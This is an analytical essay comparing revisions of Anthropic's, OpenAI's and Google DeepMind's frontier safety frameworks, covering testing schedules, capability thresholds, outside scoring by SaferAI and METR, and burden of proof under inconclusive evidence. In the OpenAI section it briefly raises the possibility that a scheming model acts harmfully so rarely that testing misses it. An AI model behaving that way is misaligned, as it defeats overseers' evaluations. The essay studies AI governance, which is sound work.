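Outside reviewers have mostly asked whether the frameworks are specific, binding and open to checking. Few have asked what a developer must do when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. Several writers compared a new version of a framework closely with its predecessor and noticed some of the changes that affect the default in that case. METR and SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, each compared twelve companies' frameworks. METR recorded which elements each framework contains, and SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks.

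### Anthropic's version 2.0

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, judged the new Responsible Scaling Policy weaker than the old one in some places and better in others. It did not discuss the clause that made Anthropic act as though a model had crossed a threshold.

The clearest complaint was about the testing schedule. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full assessment. The author pointed out that if staff check at five and a half months and again at seven and a half, the assessment comes late. On the rough scale used earlier, where the feared level is 6, a model that had tested just below that level could then reach about 7.9 before the next test, compared with 6.9 after exactly six months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already required an assessment every six months. The author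 agreed that this was the intention, but objected mainly because loose wording makes it hard to tell what a company has committed to. Another commenter defended the change because the old rule seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round of tests within three months of finishing the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take.

The author also calculated that the new AI research threshold was higher than "two years of progress in one" suggests. Two ordinary years multiply effective compute by about 1,225. If training compute keeps growing at its usual 4.2x a year, better algorithms and improvements after training must supply the remaining 292x. They supply 8.4x in an ordinary year, and 8.4 to the power of 2.67 is about 292, so that part of research would have to run about 2.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. The author added that by the time anyone observes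 such a year, progress will be faster still. This objection applies only partly, because Anthropic's threshold also counted projected acceleration.

The author's broader worry was that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided almost everything. For that reason, the author said, the policy failed the "LeCun test" of whether a policy would be good enough if other companies adopted it. The test is named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting catastrophic risks. The author wanted strong outside auditing. In the comments, an Anthropic employee objected that no outside group could yet do such an audit. A METR staff member conceded that METR had limited capacity but thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

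A member of SaferAI went further and called the new policy weaker and vaguer overall, arguing that without numerical benchmarks, Anthropic could change its criteria as its models improved. The post agreed that the research threshold was much higher and the deployment standard somewhat weaker, but not that the security standard had weakened. It also argued that the old policy had never been as precise as this criticism implied.

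### OpenAI's version 2

OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that testing should find an upper bound, which a developer can estimate by adding a conservative allowance for better elicitation. Suppose the invented model succeeds on 8 of 20 tasks, and staff think better elicitation could add up to 3 more. The upper bound is then 11 tasks, or 55%, which is over the 50% threshold although the raw score of 40% is under it. OpenAI did not commit to making such an allowance. The post also doubts that behavioural tests can show that a model is not scheming, since a scheming model might take harmful actions so rarely that none occur during testing.

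The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that version 2 felt "on net like a step backwards". He argued that a risk remains even if nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI should treat a model as High if it merely suspects High capability. This is a rule-out trigger, although he proposed it only for the Research Categories, which have no thresholds. He also argued that safeguards and pauses for Critical models must come before a model reaches the Critical level. Version 2's forecast trigger partly does this, but OpenAI must halt development only once the model has reached that level.

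Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for *Fortune* magazine in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Reviewers often reached opposite verdicts on the same change, as the table shows. "Unknown unknowns" was the beta's category for dangers nobody had yet identified.

| Change in version 2 | Verdicts in favour | Verdicts against |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion dropped | *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*; an unnamed researcher quoted by Goldman and Kahn | Mowshowitz; Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI |
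| "Unknown unknowns" dropped | *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* | Mowshowitz; Stelling and colleagues |
| Safeguards adjustable if a rival releases a dangerous system | *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*; Mowshowitz, who wanted tighter wording | Stelling and colleagues; Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI |
| Tests of fine-tuned models no longer required | none | Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher |

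OpenAI said that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. Mowshowitz replied that society could not cope with a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The harm might also be hard to reverse, because people would be persuaded not to reverse it. The researcher who defended OpenAI thought persuasion was too hard to test before release.

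Adler is right that the text of the beta required tests of fine-tuned models. According to the LessWrong post, though, OpenAI had ignored that requirement and a promise that outside auditors would check its scorecards. If so, version 2 removed promises that OpenAI was not keeping. The post's author called the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest".

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model that was dangerous without them. Mowshowitz called the new wording a large retreat, but conceded that in this respect it was "not a functional change".

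### Anthropic's version 3.0

Williams and Freund noticed a reversal in how Anthropic's safeguards depend on its rivals. The old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic might lower if competitors did less, while version 3.0 starts from a lower level and mostly promises more only if competitors do more or Anthropic has a clear lead. This change of default concerns doubt about rivals, and their account of the changes does not mention the loss of the "act as though" clause.

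The reviewers' first reaction to Anthropic's policy was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but rely on the footnote about competitors, which would give it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they preferred. They also welcomed a new commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

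This reasoning, like Anthropic's own argument about rivals, fits pauses better than it fits the rule-out clause. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also objected that Anthropic still largely judges itself. That objection may be partly out of date, since Anthropic has revised its rules on outside review, and version 3.4 of its policy covers how it selects reviewers and what access they get.

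Mowshowitz was harsher, describing the main change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. But the 2024 footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in a similar situation. Karnofsky similarly defended Anthropic by noting that it had always been able to revise the policy, though he admitted that readers could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding.

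In a second post, Mowshowitz passes on a better objection from another commentator. If Anthropic cannot trust its own measurements of the capabilities that would trigger a pause, then its experiment in governing itself is a failure, "albeit a graceful one" because Anthropic noticed. A company that distrusts its measurements has good reason to put the burden of proof on itself, but Anthropic did the opposite.

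### Google DeepMind's revisions

Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google's framework and found five changes that lowered its scores:

- Google had listed the evidence it would use to monitor released models, and now referred only to "post-market monitoring".
- It had promised to update its safety cases, and now said that it "may" do so if monitoring showed a need.
- It defined its CCLs less precisely.
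- It allowed comparisons with competitors to help justify a release.
- It no longer named the councils that oversee these decisions.

The reviewers acknowledged that such changes can reflect learning, but objected that without a change log outsiders cannot tell whether a change reflects learning or weakens the framework. Google's announcement had explained only some of the changes. The reviewers' list also omits two changes that affected the default: the removal of the option of a hold and the removal of the rule-out clause on misalignment.

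They also faulted Google for replacing its fixed testing schedule with "regular" evaluations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes testing at a regular cadence and whenever Google expected or saw exceptional progress. Google set its alert thresholds so that, if a model stayed below one, models were unlikely to reach the CCL before the next round of tests. This is a sensible safety buffer, but Google published neither the interval nor the size of the margin, so the criticism stands. The report also describes the alerts as coming "well before" a model reaches a CCL, whereas the glossary Google added in April 2026 places them only "marginally earlier". Outsiders cannot tell whether Google narrowed its buffer or only described it differently.

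### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues assessed each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% in fixed steps and combined the scores using weights. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the results for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than wording such as "may consider". The team did not judge whether a company's tests or thresholds were good, or whether it kept its promises.

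Anthropic's version 2.2 scored 34%, OpenAI's version 2 scored 33%, and Google's version 3.0 scored 20%, against a median of 18% for all twelve companies. A company that adopted the best practice found for each criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic's lead comes from governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%, partly for having a Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI leads by about 33% to 29% on average across the other three groups of criteria.

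The criteria closest to the question of inconclusive evidence make up only about an eighth of the total.

| Criterion | Weight in total | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds defined in words | 2.2% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Thresholds defined in numbers | 2.2% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Pause if safeguards cannot be shown to be adequate | 3.3% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Elicitation that matches what attackers could do | 1.5% | 75% | 90% | 50% |
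| Fixed testing intervals | 1.3% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Allowance for improvements after training | 0.8% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Clear procedure for deciding whether to proceed | 1.6% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Under the criterion on pausing, the developer bears the burden of proof only for its safeguards, once a model has crossed a threshold. The criteria on elicitation and later improvements give credit for cautious measurement. None of these criteria covers cases where staff still cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 75% for their decision procedures, although only Anthropic's specified what to do in such cases.

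In the team's underlying model, which is worded as a rule-in trigger, safeguards must reach a set threshold if a measure of risk reaches its matching threshold. When the team assessed Amazon, they quoted its promise to act "when evaluations demonstrate" that a threshold had been crossed, but only to show which risks Amazon covers. They suggested, among other things, that Amazon add more threshold levels and link its thresholds more closely to its tests. They praised Anthropic for specifying in advance what evidence would show that a model is below a threshold, which was the closest they came to crediting a framework for what it requires a developer to show.

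Deleting the "act as though" clause from version 2.2 would probably have barely changed Anthropic's score. Even a new criterion for the default, weighted the same as the one for thresholds defined in words, could change a company's total by only about 2 points. Stelling and colleagues suggested that version 1.0 would have scored better than version 2.2 on escalation procedures because it had a numerical buffer and a plan for pausing. That judgement is fair about detail, but it leaves out the credit due for moving the burden of proof.

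Some of the scoring is also uneven. The summary for Google praises its three named councils, which version 3.0 had removed. The team also criticised Anthropic for narrowing its security standard without justification a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic's changelog had given a brief justification.

METR's December 2025 survey records which of nine common elements each policy contains, such as capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and a testing schedule, but does not score the policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all nine, so the survey does not distinguish them. METR credits OpenAI with provisions on how often to test, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 0%. The two differ because OpenAI promises to test before release but sets no fixed interval. METR also has no category for inconclusive evidence. Neither its survey nor Stelling and colleagues'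 scoring can therefore show whether a revision tightened or loosened the default.

### Checkable tests or a required showing

Anthropic's 2024 revision is hard to judge because it made two changes at once. It moved the burden of proof onto the company and removed the fixed test that outsiders could check. SaferAI's critic considered the loss of the test decisive, because a company that judges its own case can always decide that it has met the burden. The argument for the revision is that a doubtful result under a fixed test leaves the old safeguards in place, whereas the revision requires the company to strengthen them unless it can show that it doesn't need to.

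Version 1.0 supports the critic less than one might expect. It set a numerical mark, 50%, only for self-replication, and the five tasks behind it were placeholders. Even then, an Anthropic employee and an outside critic could disagree about whether that mark was the threshold or a warning. Outsiders could compare a reported score with the mark, but they could not check how hard staff had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

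Two later decisions support opposite conclusions about which kind of rule is stricter. A rule that relied only on Anthropic's trial with people would have cleared Claude Opus 4, but the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, so it applied them. With Claude Opus 4.6, a fixed test set at the company's rule-out scores would probably have been triggered, but the executives accepted other evidence, mainly the views of staff. Requiring a company to rule out a risk is stricter than a fixed test when the people judging the evidence admit their doubts, but less strict when they don't.

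*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* moved some way between these positions. It first criticised Anthropic for abandoning specific security measures. After a commenter replied that the new standard was clearer about which attackers it had to stop, the author decided that tying a company to particular measures could waste resources, because nobody knows in advance which will matter most. The author came to prefer broader commitments, but thought strong versions of them needed outside auditing. Anthropic did promise roughly annual outside reviews under version 2.2, for which Stelling and colleagues gave it 75%, but these covered whether staff had followed the procedure, not whether the case for a model was any good.

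A developer could combine the two approaches. In the invented example, it could announce that only a score of 5 or fewer out of 20 will clear a model, and that any other result brings stronger safeguards. Outsiders could check the score, and an uncertain result would count against the developer. Anthropic came close to this when it set scores on its two long virology tasks for ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded the rule-out score on both, but Anthropic still cleared it because nothing in the policy tied the decision to those scores. A published cutoff would not catch a danger that the tasks miss or make up for weak elicitation, so someone, preferably outside the company, would still have to judge the wider case.

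The critic's complaint applies more strongly to Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's version 2. Neither framework has published pass marks or a general rule that counts doubt about a model's capability against the company.

Checkable wording also matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could fairly easily show that a company had ignored a published score, but it would be much harder to show that executives should not have been satisfied with their staff's argument.
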